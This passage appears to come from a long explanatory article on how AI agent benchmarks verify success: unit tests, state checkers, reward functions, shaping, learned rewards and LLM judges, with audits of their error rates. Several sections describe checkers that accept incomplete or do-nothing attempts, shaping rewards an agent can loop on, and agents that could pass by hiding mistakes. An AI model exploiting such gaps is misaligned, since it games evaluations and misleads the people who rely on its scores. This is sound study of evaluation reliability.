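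These reviews relied on people reading the tasks, whereas *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers by running attempts already known to be correct or incorrect. For each of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the researchers altered the reference solution to make "near misses", for example by omitting a step or slightly changing a value. They also made harmless variants, such as one with an extra lookup. The checker classified every attempt correctly on 89 tasks. On 33, it accepted at least one near miss and rejected only 53% of them on average. On the remaining 24, the right outcome was an unchanged database, so the do-nothing agent passed the comparison.

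The checkers never rejected a harmless variant. But an extra lookup departs very little from the reference, so this is only weak evidence that they would accept an unanticipated correct solution.

### Tests for code

For programming tasks, the usual specification is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with an expected value. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives the agent the code of an open-source project and a report of a problem in it, then checks the agent's repair with the tests from the developers' own solution. Some of these tests fail before the repair and must pass afterwards, while others already pass and must still pass. The first group specifies what must change, written ¬pTp in von Wright's notation, and the second specifies what must stay the same, written pTp.

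But a test covers only the inputs its author chose, so a wrong repair can pass if none of them reveals the error. A correct repair can fail if a test depends on a detail the report never mentioned, such as the wording of an error message. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI in 2024. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and 68.3% of the tasks were discarded. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of those 500 had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

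OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified again in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate is probably lower for the rest. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, has gone through a similar cycle, with OpenAI publishing a further audit of coding evaluations in July 2026 and Scale AI releasing a second version of the benchmark in September.

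Tests written specifically for a benchmark can have these problems too. The checks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, were written by hand to accept any implementation with the right behaviour. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the correct solutions, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. They found similar gaps in Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks. One of its checkers compares five totals after a data-processing job but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks when the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

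A stronger kind of test tries to use the result for the user's actual purpose. In *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to set up the software from a published research paper on an empty machine. A hidden checker then runs a small version of one of the paper's experiments. For a paper on training language models more efficiently, it trains on 64 examples for three steps and looks for a file that only the paper's own method produces. An agent that installed the right packages but broke the method would fail. To guard against rejecting correct work, Wang and colleagues confirmed that their own installation passed on all 51 tasks. This covers only one correct solution per task, so the checker might still reject a different correct solution.

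### How often a recorded failure is wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed the 74 attempts the models disagreed on and 30 they agreed on.

The audit found 23 wrong verdicts, or 15.3%. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task and the checker rejected it. In the other seven, the task was impossible. One task was to find the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery, and another led to a search engine that required visitors to prove they were human.

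| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Impossible task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

WorkArena's checkers read specific fields in the records of a business application, while WebArena's often compare an answer with a stored text. The samples are too small to establish that the first method is more reliable, though that would make sense. With no errors in 24 attempts, WorkArena's true error rate could be as high as about 14%, and OSWorld's could be as low as 10%. The reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 attempts that all of them reviewed, one model considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one group of people considered 20.2% wrong. Those 104 attempts were harder than average because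 they included all the attempts on which the models had disagreed.

The audit cannot detect false acceptances, because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures. Adding the wrongly rejected attempts to an agent's score therefore wouldn't reliably measure its true ability. If an agent has a recorded success rate of 60% and 10.7% of its recorded failures were actually correct, counting them would raise its score by about four points. But if 7% of its recorded successes were wrong, removing them would lower the score by about the same amount. The results for τ²-bench and DeepSWE suggest that false acceptances are common enough to matter.

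### Having models write the checkers

People wrote nearly all the checkers described so far, which is slow and evidently doesn't prevent errors. Most requests from real users come with no checker. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a system in which a language model writes the checker. The model receives the task and the initial state of the environment, but no reference solution or attempts, and writes a program to judge attempts made later.

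Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent. The first is a description of the evidence the checker will receive, and a rule that the state of the environment overrides anything said in the conversation. In one banking task, the agent being tested had to verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. A checker written without Veritas also accepted the customer mentioning her date of birth in conversation, so it passed an attempt with no such record. The second addition is a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airlines, for requirements that a task leaves unstated. The third is a list of nine principles, including that a checker should ignore details the task leaves open and reject an attempt that only claims success.

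Zhang and colleagues compared the generated checkers with the official ones, using only tasks and attempts for which the official verdict had passed their tests. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and counted a missing verdict as an error. All the systems used the model GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Best of seven ordinary coding agents | Veritas |
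|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | 0.474 | 0.548 |

If a third of all attempts deserve to pass and the checker passes a third, a κ of 0.787 means that about 90% of its verdicts are right. Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but by small margins. Its lead of 0.061 over the runner-up, Claude Code, on τ²-bench was smaller than the 0.083 difference between two runs of Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues designed Veritas on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in this comparison, so the last two rows are the fairer test. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GLM-5.2, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare the two.

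The generated checkers are mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, Veritas's checkers rejected the do-nothing attempt on 97% of tasks but accepted the reference solution on only 45%. A benchmark that used them would mark most correct work as failed. Giving the model more information did not solve this by itself. On τ²-bench, Veritas without the nine principles scored 0.250, while the same coding agent with no additions scored 0.563, because the model given more information wrote more checks, which rejected more correct attempts.

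For training, a checker that is too strict is arguably better than one that is too lenient, because rewarding a failed attempt teaches the agent the wrong thing, whereas withholding a deserved reward means it learns less. But if the checker accepts only solutions that resemble what its author expected, training will favour those and discourage equally good alternatives.

### Where the interpretation goes

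One difficulty in writing a checker is that a precise program can still misinterpret the instruction. In one of the airline tasks, a customer books a cheap ticket and asks to use all of her free baggage allowance, which is one bag because she is a silver member. The model that wrote the checker did not have access to the airline's rules. Working in plain Claude Code, it assumed that the cheapest fare includes no free bags, so its checker required zero and rejected a correct booking. With the additions from Veritas, it found a rule in the library that ties the allowance to membership, and the new checker accepted the booking.

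Whoever translates an instruction into a formula therefore still has to interpret it. For "move the budget review to Friday", one formula requires 11:00, another accepts any free hour, and a third requires the original hour of 10:00, which conflicts with the dentist. Logic determines which calendars satisfy each formula, but not which formula the owner meant. Writing the labelling function also requires interpretation, because that function determines whether the agent has "asked the team".

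Moving the problem still helps. The designer has to choose a reading before seeing any attempts, and every agent is then held to the same one. The mistake about the free bag is visible in a single line of code, where a reviewer can correct it. Because a formula or program can be evaluated on any attempt, the designer can test it with near misses and harmless variants before relying on it.

The same permanence makes a mistake more harmful, because if the goal database is wrong, every agent that does the task correctly is marked as failing, on every run, until somebody notices. Careful review is clearly worth the effort for a benchmark that thousands of people will use, but the owner of the calendar would need longer to check a formula for her request than to look at Friday and see whether the budget review is there.

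## Defining success by a reward function

A formula returns true or false, while a reward function returns a number. Developers mostly use this number for training, but it can also define success. If a model learns the reward function from examples, nobody has to specify what a correct calendar looks like.

### A reward for the required change

In the standard definition, which Luketina and colleagues give, a reward function R: S × A × S → ℝ takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns a number. The agent should find a policy that maximises the expected value of

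r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1.

For an instruction with required change G, the simplest reward is 1 if (s0, sT) is in G when the agent stops, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total reward is the probability of success. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, success at step 10 is worth 0.91 and success at step 100 only 0.37. An agent that maximises the expected discounted reward would therefore choose a 50% chance of success at step 10 over certain success at step 100, whereas the calendar's owner would probably choose the certain success.

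This reward also needs s0, which R does not receive. Suppose the owner says "move the budget review one day later", and the calendar now shows the review on Tuesday. If the agent has just moved it there from Monday, stopping must be worth more than moving it again, but if the review was there from the start, moving it to Wednesday must be worth more than stopping. The rewards from this point on depend only on the current calendar and the agent's next steps. Both cases have the same calendar and the same available steps, so no choice of reward values can satisfy both requirements.

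The remedy is to store a copy of s0 in the state, so that the reward can compare the initial calendar with the current one. This squares the number of possible states, which is hardly a problem for a program that compares two calendars but can be one for a learning method that treats every pair as a separate case. When remembering a few values is enough, a reward machine adds fewer states.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

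A reward that depends only on the current step is called a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined which tasks such rewards can express. In the simplest of their three definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies have the same expected total reward from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. The other two definitions treat a task as a ranking of policies and as a ranking of trajectories, respectively. For each definition, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

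An example with two states and two actions is enough to show this. Suppose an agent must announce the new time of the budget review and then the new time of the design review, each by email or chat. The owner accepts either channel but wants the same one for both. Let b₁ and b₂ be the rewards for announcing the budget review by email and by chat, and d₁ and d₂ the corresponding rewards for the design review.

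| Budget review | Design review | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| email | email | b₁ + d₁ | yes |
| chat | chat | b₂ + d₂ | yes |
| email | chat | b₁ + d₂ | no |
| chat | email | b₂ + d₁ | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to b₁ + b₂ + d₁ + d₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable totals therefore cannot both be higher than the unacceptable ones. The same holds with discounting, which multiplies d₁ and d₂ by γ.

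Abel and colleagues use the reverse of this task, in which the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. They also mention an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction. By their argument, if always using email and always using chat are both optimal, then email is optimal for the first announcement and chat is optimal for the second, so mixing them must be optimal too.

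This limit is often harmless in training. A developer could give a reward of 1 for each email and 0 for each chat message, and the agent would learn to use email both times, which is acceptable. But this reward would be a bad definition of success, because an agent that used chat twice would score 0 and one that mixed the channels would score 1.

Memory also solves this problem. If the state includes the sent messages, the reward can check both channels when the agent stops. Abel and colleagues take the state as given, but a benchmark designer can usually choose what it contains. For the designer, the theorem mainly shows what happens when the state leaves out something the task depends on.

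Inexpressible tasks are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. This is a problem for a developer who wants to use the same reward across thousands of users' calendars.

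*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies three more classes that include inexpressible tasks: tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters as well as the average result, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do. "Make sure you can always restore the old calendar" is a modal task. A record of the agent's past actions may not be enough to check it, because the agent may never have tried to restore anything.

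### Sparse rewards and shaping

Even when a reward of 1 for the completed change expresses the task correctly, it can be hard to learn from because it is sparse, meaning that the agent rarely earns it. Suppose the agent needs four correct actions in a row to move the review, and at first picks each one at random from 20 possibilities. It will succeed in about one attempt in 160,000. All its other attempts earn 0, including those where it gets three actions right.

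Developers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called shaping. Suppose the developer gives the agent 0.5 each time it opens the form for editing the review. With γ = 0.99, an agent that opens the form at its first step and finishes the task at its fourth earns 0.5 + 0.97 = 1.47. If there is no time limit, an agent that opens and closes the form forever earns about 25, so the best policy never finishes the task.

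In the classic case, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), a simulated cyclist earned extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting that reward repeatedly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem with a robot footballer whose bonuses for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

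Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number, usually higher for states closer to success. The extra reward for going from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be 0.5 while the form is open and 0 otherwise. Opening the form then gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495. Closing it on the next step gives −0.5, which is discounted to −0.495, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing the form.

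The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. The discounted extra rewards for T steps add up to γᵀΦ(sT) − Φ(s0), because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets Φ to 0 in all states where an attempt ends, the sum is −Φ(s0). This amount is the same for every policy, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. In robotics, however, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that developers had mostly used ordinary shaping, which can change the optimal policy.

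Developers can add shaping rewards in training to help an agent learn, but they should use only the original reward of 1 or 0 to decide whether a finished attempt succeeded.

### Learning the reward from goal states

Somebody still has to write the test behind that 1 or 0. For "build an L-like shape from red blocks", the program would have to recognise every position and orientation of the shape and ignore blocks of other colours. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a neural network to do this instead. Their method, AGILE, was an early attempt to learn what instructions require from examples of the result. It trains two networks together:

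1. The agent receives an instruction and acts in a grid world, where it can walk around and carry blocks.
2. A reward model receives an instruction and an image of the current state, and estimates the probability that the state satisfies the instruction.
3. The reward model's positive examples are instructions paired with correct goal states. Its negative examples are the states the agent reaches while trying to follow instructions.
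4. The agent earns 1 at every step where the estimated probability is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The negative examples cause a problem once the agent improves. When the agent builds a correct L, the method adds that state to the negatives, so the reward model learns to reject correct work and the agent gets worse. To prevent this, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the agent's states by estimated probability of success and discarded the highest. Discarding the top 75% worked best. When they discarded fewer, the agent learned faster at first but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps.

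The researchers first tested AGILE on 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. They also wrote a correct reward function for these instructions to check the learned one. AGILE's agent succeeded in 99.5% of attempts, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the correct reward function. AGILE did equally well on instructions it had not seen in training. But with 8,000 example goal states it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, and its best results required more than 100,000.

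The word "above" was ambiguous, and Bahdanau and colleagues decided arbitrarily that it meant "immediately above". The reward model had to learn this from the examples. Even when the reward is learned, whoever selects the examples has to interpret the instruction, and that interpretation is harder to inspect than one written as a line of code.

Bahdanau and colleagues wrote no reward function for the block-arrangement experiments. The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct goal states between them, and the reward model saw 100,000 of these, or about 0.03%. Half of the attempts began with four blocks of one colour, and the other half added four blocks of a second colour, which the agent was supposed to leave out of the shape. The researchers trained ten pairs of agent and reward model for each kind of attempt and kept the pair whose agent earned the most reward from its own model. People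 then judged the final states of 200 attempts.

The agent built the correct shape 58% of the time. It succeeded in 92% of attempts with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight. With eight, it tended towards the right shape, but the extra blocks got in its way. This suggests that the agent had more trouble moving the blocks than the reward model had recognising the shapes. However, the 58% doesn't measure how often the reward model was right.

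AGILE's reward model is an end-state criterion, because its only inputs are the instruction and the current state. It could learn "the review is on Friday" but not "move the review one day later", unless its input also included the starting calendar. It also learns to ignore anything that varies freely among the correct examples. That is useful for blocks of the wrong colour, but if the dentist appointment is at a different time in every example calendar, the model will learn to accept calendars in which the agent has moved it.

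### Learning the reward from demonstrations

A demonstration shows the whole route to a goal state, not only the result, so one can look for a reward that would make that route a good choice. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) used this approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, in simulated houses. The instructions were "go to X" or "move X to Y", and each training task came with ten demonstrations. The method first computes the best policy under its current reward. It then raises the reward for situations and actions that are more common in the demonstrations than under that policy, and lowers it for those that are less common.

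The aim was a reward function that works in unfamiliar houses. For the instruction "go to the fruit bowl", an agent that copies actions needs a different route in every house, but a reward function only has to recognise a fruit bowl. The table below gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks in familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the best actions | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
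| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| Reward learned as in AGILE's predecessor, with exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward learned from the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

In new houses, the learned reward led to success more than four times as often as copying actions, which supports the case for specifying an outcome instead of a sequence of steps. The comparison with AGILE is less fair because AGILE had to learn by trial and error, while the methods in the last two rows could compute the best policy from a complete map of the house. The third row is a better comparison, and the learned reward's advantage over it in new houses is about eight points.

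One common mistake of the learned reward functions was rewarding the agent for carrying an object to its destination without putting it down, a false acceptance of a half-finished change. Fu and colleagues say this is why the agent did worse at moving objects than at navigation. The agent did worse at moving objects in new houses, where it completed 32.1% of those tasks and 39.4% of the navigation tasks, but on new tasks in familiar houses it did better at moving objects.

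These experiments also show how much sparse rewards can hinder learning. With the reward from the last row, exact planning solved 65.7% of the tasks in new houses, while an ordinary learning algorithm solved 9.2%. Adding potential-based shaping raised the learning algorithm's result to 57.5%, but the researchers computed the potential from the optimal policy, which a developer would not normally know.

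Both of these reward models had to learn what "above" or "fruit bowl" looks like from the researchers' own data. A developer can now give a screenshot to a general vision-language model and ask whether the task is complete, as Sahu and Pandey did for their Fiverr agent in 2026. This removes the need for thousands of examples, but the verdict depends on the judgement of a model that was not trained on the task.

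### Taking targets from the environment

*STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither instructions nor learned rewards. A program explores an environment at random, and the observations it encounters become targets. The agent starts where the exploration started and receives a reward of 1 if it obtains the target observation, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to write a checker because the target also serves as the test.

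Lei and colleagues used two text-based environments, ALFWorld for household chores and ScienceWorld for school science experiments. They removed error messages and other uninformative observations, then replayed the actions leading to each remaining observation three times and kept the observations that appeared every time. These became the targets for 4,256 tasks in ALFWorld and 8,000 in ScienceWorld. One target lists the contents of an open fridge, and another is the message that the agent has heated a potato in the microwave.

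Rewards here are sparse too, since the text has to match exactly, apart from minor formatting. The agent makes eight attempts at each target, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, none beats the average, so the method discards the group and tries another target. Training therefore concentrates on targets that the agent reaches some of the time.

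The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on each environment's ordinary tasks. The table shows average success rates as percentages. "Ordinary training" means reinforcement learning on tasks that people specified.

| Training | ALFWorld, 4B | ScienceWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 8B | ScienceWorld, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 23.6 | 75.2 | 31.5 |
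| State2State only | 44.9 | 21.0 | 77.2 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary training only | 86.1 | 49.6 | 92.4 | 52.1 |
| State2State, then ordinary training | 92.0 | 55.5 | 97.5 | 56.0 |

State2State alone helped in three of the four settings, though only the smaller model in ALFWorld improved by much. The smaller model got slightly worse in ScienceWorld, and Lei and colleagues suggest that exact targets were too hard for it. State2State helped in all four settings when used as preparation for ordinary training, by about four to six points.

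Some of this gain could come from the extra training alone, since the combined method had up to 80 more steps. A smaller experiment controlled for this. Before ordinary training in ALFWorld, one copy of the 4B model trained on State2State targets in ScienceWorld, and another trained for the same number of steps on ScienceWorld's ordinary tasks. The first reached 89.4% in ALFWorld and the second reached 86.9%, compared with 86.1% for a model without this earlier training. The targets therefore seem to help, although a difference of 2.5 points is small.

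Lei and colleagues also tried the method on a phone interface, where screens rarely match exactly. The reward was a similarity score that weighted the screen's structure and text at 0.8 and its appearance at 0.2. The agent's score on 117 tasks rose from 0.275 to 0.308, a gain of about four tasks. A similarity score is a weaker test than an exact match. If the target calendar screen shows the budget review on Friday, a screen showing it on Monday could look very similar, and the agent would earn most of the reward.

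Matching an observation, even exactly, differs from reaching a state. The list of what is in the fridge leaves out the rest of the kitchen, so an agent could match it after breaking every plate. The message about the potato describes an action, and the agent can obtain it only by performing that action. These flaws matter little when an agent is practising using an environment, which the results suggest is useful. They would matter more if developers used the same test to decide whether an agent had carried out a user's request. The user would also have to supply the target, such as a picture of her calendar with the budget review already on Friday at 11:00.

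## Leaving the verdict to people or to language models

The main argument for leaving the verdict to a person or a language model is that nobody has to list the acceptable results in advance. Most users can recognise an acceptable result without having pictured it first. The owner of the calendar would probably be happy with the budget review at 12:30 on Friday, but a checker that accepts only the seven free hourly slots would reject it.

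*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena. The agent must find which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine, and the official checker accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park". It rejects a full sentence that names the park, which a person would accept. Most of the wrong verdicts in the audit by Dong and colleagues were also rejections of correct work.

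A person or language model can judge whether an agent followed an instruction that no fixed rule captures, such as "decline politely". But somebody still has to decide what to ask the judge, which evidence to supply and whose standard to apply.

### What to ask the judge

Rosset and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a verifier for web tasks that decides whether an attempt succeeded by asking "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" In the notation used so far, this makes the required change

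G = {(s0, sT) : a reasonable user who gave the instruction in s0 would consider it done in sT}.

A checker tests whether the final state is on a list or satisfies a formula. Here, a hypothetical person's reaction determines which states count.

Users' judgments and automatic checks can disagree in both directions. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, which an exact comparison would reject. They also assume that users would not forgive an agent for adding an unrequested warranty to a purchase, which a checker that looked only for the product would accept. More debatably, they expect a user who mainly wants a restaurant table to be flexible about the booking site, even if she named one. She may have named it because she has credit there.

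Reasonable users can also disagree with each other. The 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had a secondary venue in Mexico City, and Rosset and colleagues ask whether an answer about the conference's location may omit it. A judge decides such a question again for every attempt, rather than once, as the author of a checker does.

The wording also doesn't specify how much the reasonable user knows. In one attempt, an agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. It reported an improvement of 6.2% on a standard measure, but the page it had read gave 2.8%. A user who saw only the answer would probably have considered the task done. The verifier compared the answer with the agent's screenshots and marked the figure as an error. In effect, it judges the attempt as a reasonable user would if she knew everything the verifier knows. This is the better standard, since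 otherwise an agent could succeed by hiding its mistakes.

### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts for language models. It takes an instruction and the record of an attempt, including all screenshots, and goes through these steps:

1. A model writes a rubric, a list of criteria worth a certain number of points each. It sees only the instruction.
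2. A model scores the rubric using only the text record of the agent's actions.
3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the program keeps the most relevant ones for every criterion.
4. A model extracts the evidence from these screenshots, decides which conditional criteria apply, and scores the rubric again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot counts.
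5. A model searches the attempt for unrequested actions with lasting effects.
6. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
7. A model identifies the steps at which the agent went wrong and classifies each error.

The verifier writes the rubric in a separate step before scoring because, when an earlier version did both in one step, the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Even with separate steps, a model can add requirements that the user never stated. For a task to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify, an early rubric also required ticket prices and links, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. The improved rubric left these out, and the same attempt scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's total improvement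 in agreement with people.

Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion matters in long attempts, because a judge that sees only the last few screenshots can miss an early mistake, and one that sees them all at once may overlook the relevant one. This approach requires many model calls. For a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier made 65, including 47 to rate the screenshots.

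The fifth step is separate because a rubric written in advance cannot list everything that might go wrong. In one task, the agent had to compare the shipping options for a car part at two shops, but it also put the part in the shopping cart, which no criterion covered. This step serves the same purpose as the rule D ⊆ Q ∪ P, except that a model decides which changes the instruction permits.

### Process and outcome

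The verifier gives two results. The *outcome* is a yes or no answer to the reasonable-user question. The *process score* measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task:

process score = points earned / points available,

where both sums cover only the criteria that apply.

One user asked for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the price. Its score was 10/13, or 0.77, just below the 0.8 that counted as success in the comparisons with people. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 9/9.

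The process score penalises avoidable mistakes, including choosing the wrong product, making unsupported claims and giving up after one attempt. It doesn't penalise the agent for things outside its control, such as a sold-out product or a page that requires a login the agent doesn't have. The agent loses points for an early mistake only once. One agent, asked to find which member of two bands had the longest surname and report his net worth, chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.

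Applied to the calendar, the rules would give results like these:

| What happens | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moves the review to a free hour on Friday | success | success |
| The server rejects every change, and the agent reports this | success | failure |
| The agent moves the design review instead | failure | failure |
| The agent moves the budget review and deletes the dentist appointment | loses points | failure |

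Only the outcome score measures whether the required change occurred. The process score is useful in training, where a developer would not want to penalize an agent that did the right thing but failed because the server was down. But used alone, it would give that agent full marks even though the user's budget review was still on Monday.

### How well it agrees with people

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues assembled CUAVerifierBench, which contains 246 attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and at least two raters hired through the company Browserbase labelled each of the other 106. The comparison included two older verifiers. WebVoyager's verifier gives a model the screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and adds the full list of actions. The table compares the verifiers' outcome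 verdicts with the human labels, with the in-house set first and the Browserbase set second.

| Verifier | Failed attempts accepted | Successful attempts rejected | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebJudge | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed attempt, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. The choice of verifier can therefore greatly change a benchmark score. On WebVoyager's tasks, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% with the original verifier and 37.9% with the Universal Verifier.

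Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the verifier's design, but the Universal Verifier's very low rate of false acceptances also depends on its newer model. It used GPT-5.2, while the older verifiers used GPT-4o and o4-mini. When WebVoyager's verifier also used GPT-5.2, it accepted only 10% of the failed attempts in the in-house set, though it rejected 44% of the successful ones. When the Universal Verifier used GPT-4o, it accepted 36% of the failures, but it still agreed with people better than the older design did with the same model (κ of 0.53 compared with 0.31).

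The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is weaker than it looks. The in-house experts followed the same guidelines as the verifier, and its designer used their labels to improve it over 32 experiments. The Browserbase set is therefore the fairer test, but its κ of 0.58 is based on labels that the raters gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The labels they gave beforehand had a κ of only 0.39 with the verifier, while the raters' κ with each other was 0.57. The verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that the raters had first labeled successful.

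After seeing the verdicts, the raters changed 34 of their outcome labels, 31 from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. For example, one rater had accepted an attempt in which the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Other raters may have deferred to a confident explanation. Showing some raters a deliberately wrong verdict would have helped to distinguish correction from deference. Until somebody does this, the blind labels are the safer measure of agreement.

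### Judges that accept too much or too little

The larger AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 attempts by agents built on four models, on tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled whether the agent in each attempt succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself pointlessly. Two of them labelled the same subset of attempts and agreed about success in 89.3% of cases.

Lù and colleagues then tested 12 model judges. They mainly reported precision, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, because developers often train agents on the attempts a judge accepts. The judge with the highest precision, 69.8%, used GPT-4o. Its recall, the share of successful attempts that it accepted, was 83.1%. The benchmarks' official checkers had a higher precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%.

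The GPT-4o judge accepted roughly 14% of the failed attempts. These made up 30% of the attempts it accepted, giving it a precision of 70%, because only about 27% of all attempts had succeeded. A judge with the same error rates would have a higher precision if the agents succeeded more often.

The official checkers and the GPT-4o judge both distorted the scores. On the WebArena tasks, the experts found that the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 55.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% according to the judge and 30.8% according to the checkers. The experts also ranked the GPT-4o agent above the Qwen2.5-VL agent, with success rates of 42.3% and 33.3%, but the checkers and the judge both ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher.

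The judges were even worse at detecting side effects. Only about 7% of the attempts that a GPT-4o mini judge flagged for side effects actually had them, so rejecting every flagged attempt would discard a lot of good work. This judge's precision for success was also lower when it received both a screenshot and a text version of the final page than when it received the screenshot alone.

The 70% ceiling is now out of date. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer models on 292 of these attempts without screenshots. The general-purpose language models had a precision of 77% to 89% but a recall of only 35% to 65%. Like the Universal Verifier, they accepted fewer failures but missed many successes. A smaller model trained specifically to make decisions did the reverse, with a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%. How strict a judge should be therefore depends on its use. Strict judges, like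 strict checkers, suit training, but a benchmark whose judge had a recall of 50% would badly underrate the agents.

### When a program does better

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared checker programs with a model judge. It has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, each with a checker that reads the application's files, databases or internal state. People, the checkers and the model judge assessed 120 completed attempts using the same list of criteria. The judge read the agent's actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence and inspected their screenshots, and could request more screenshots.

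The checkers matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual criteria, where the checkers agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. A task has about seven criteria on average, and one wrong answer can reverse the verdict.

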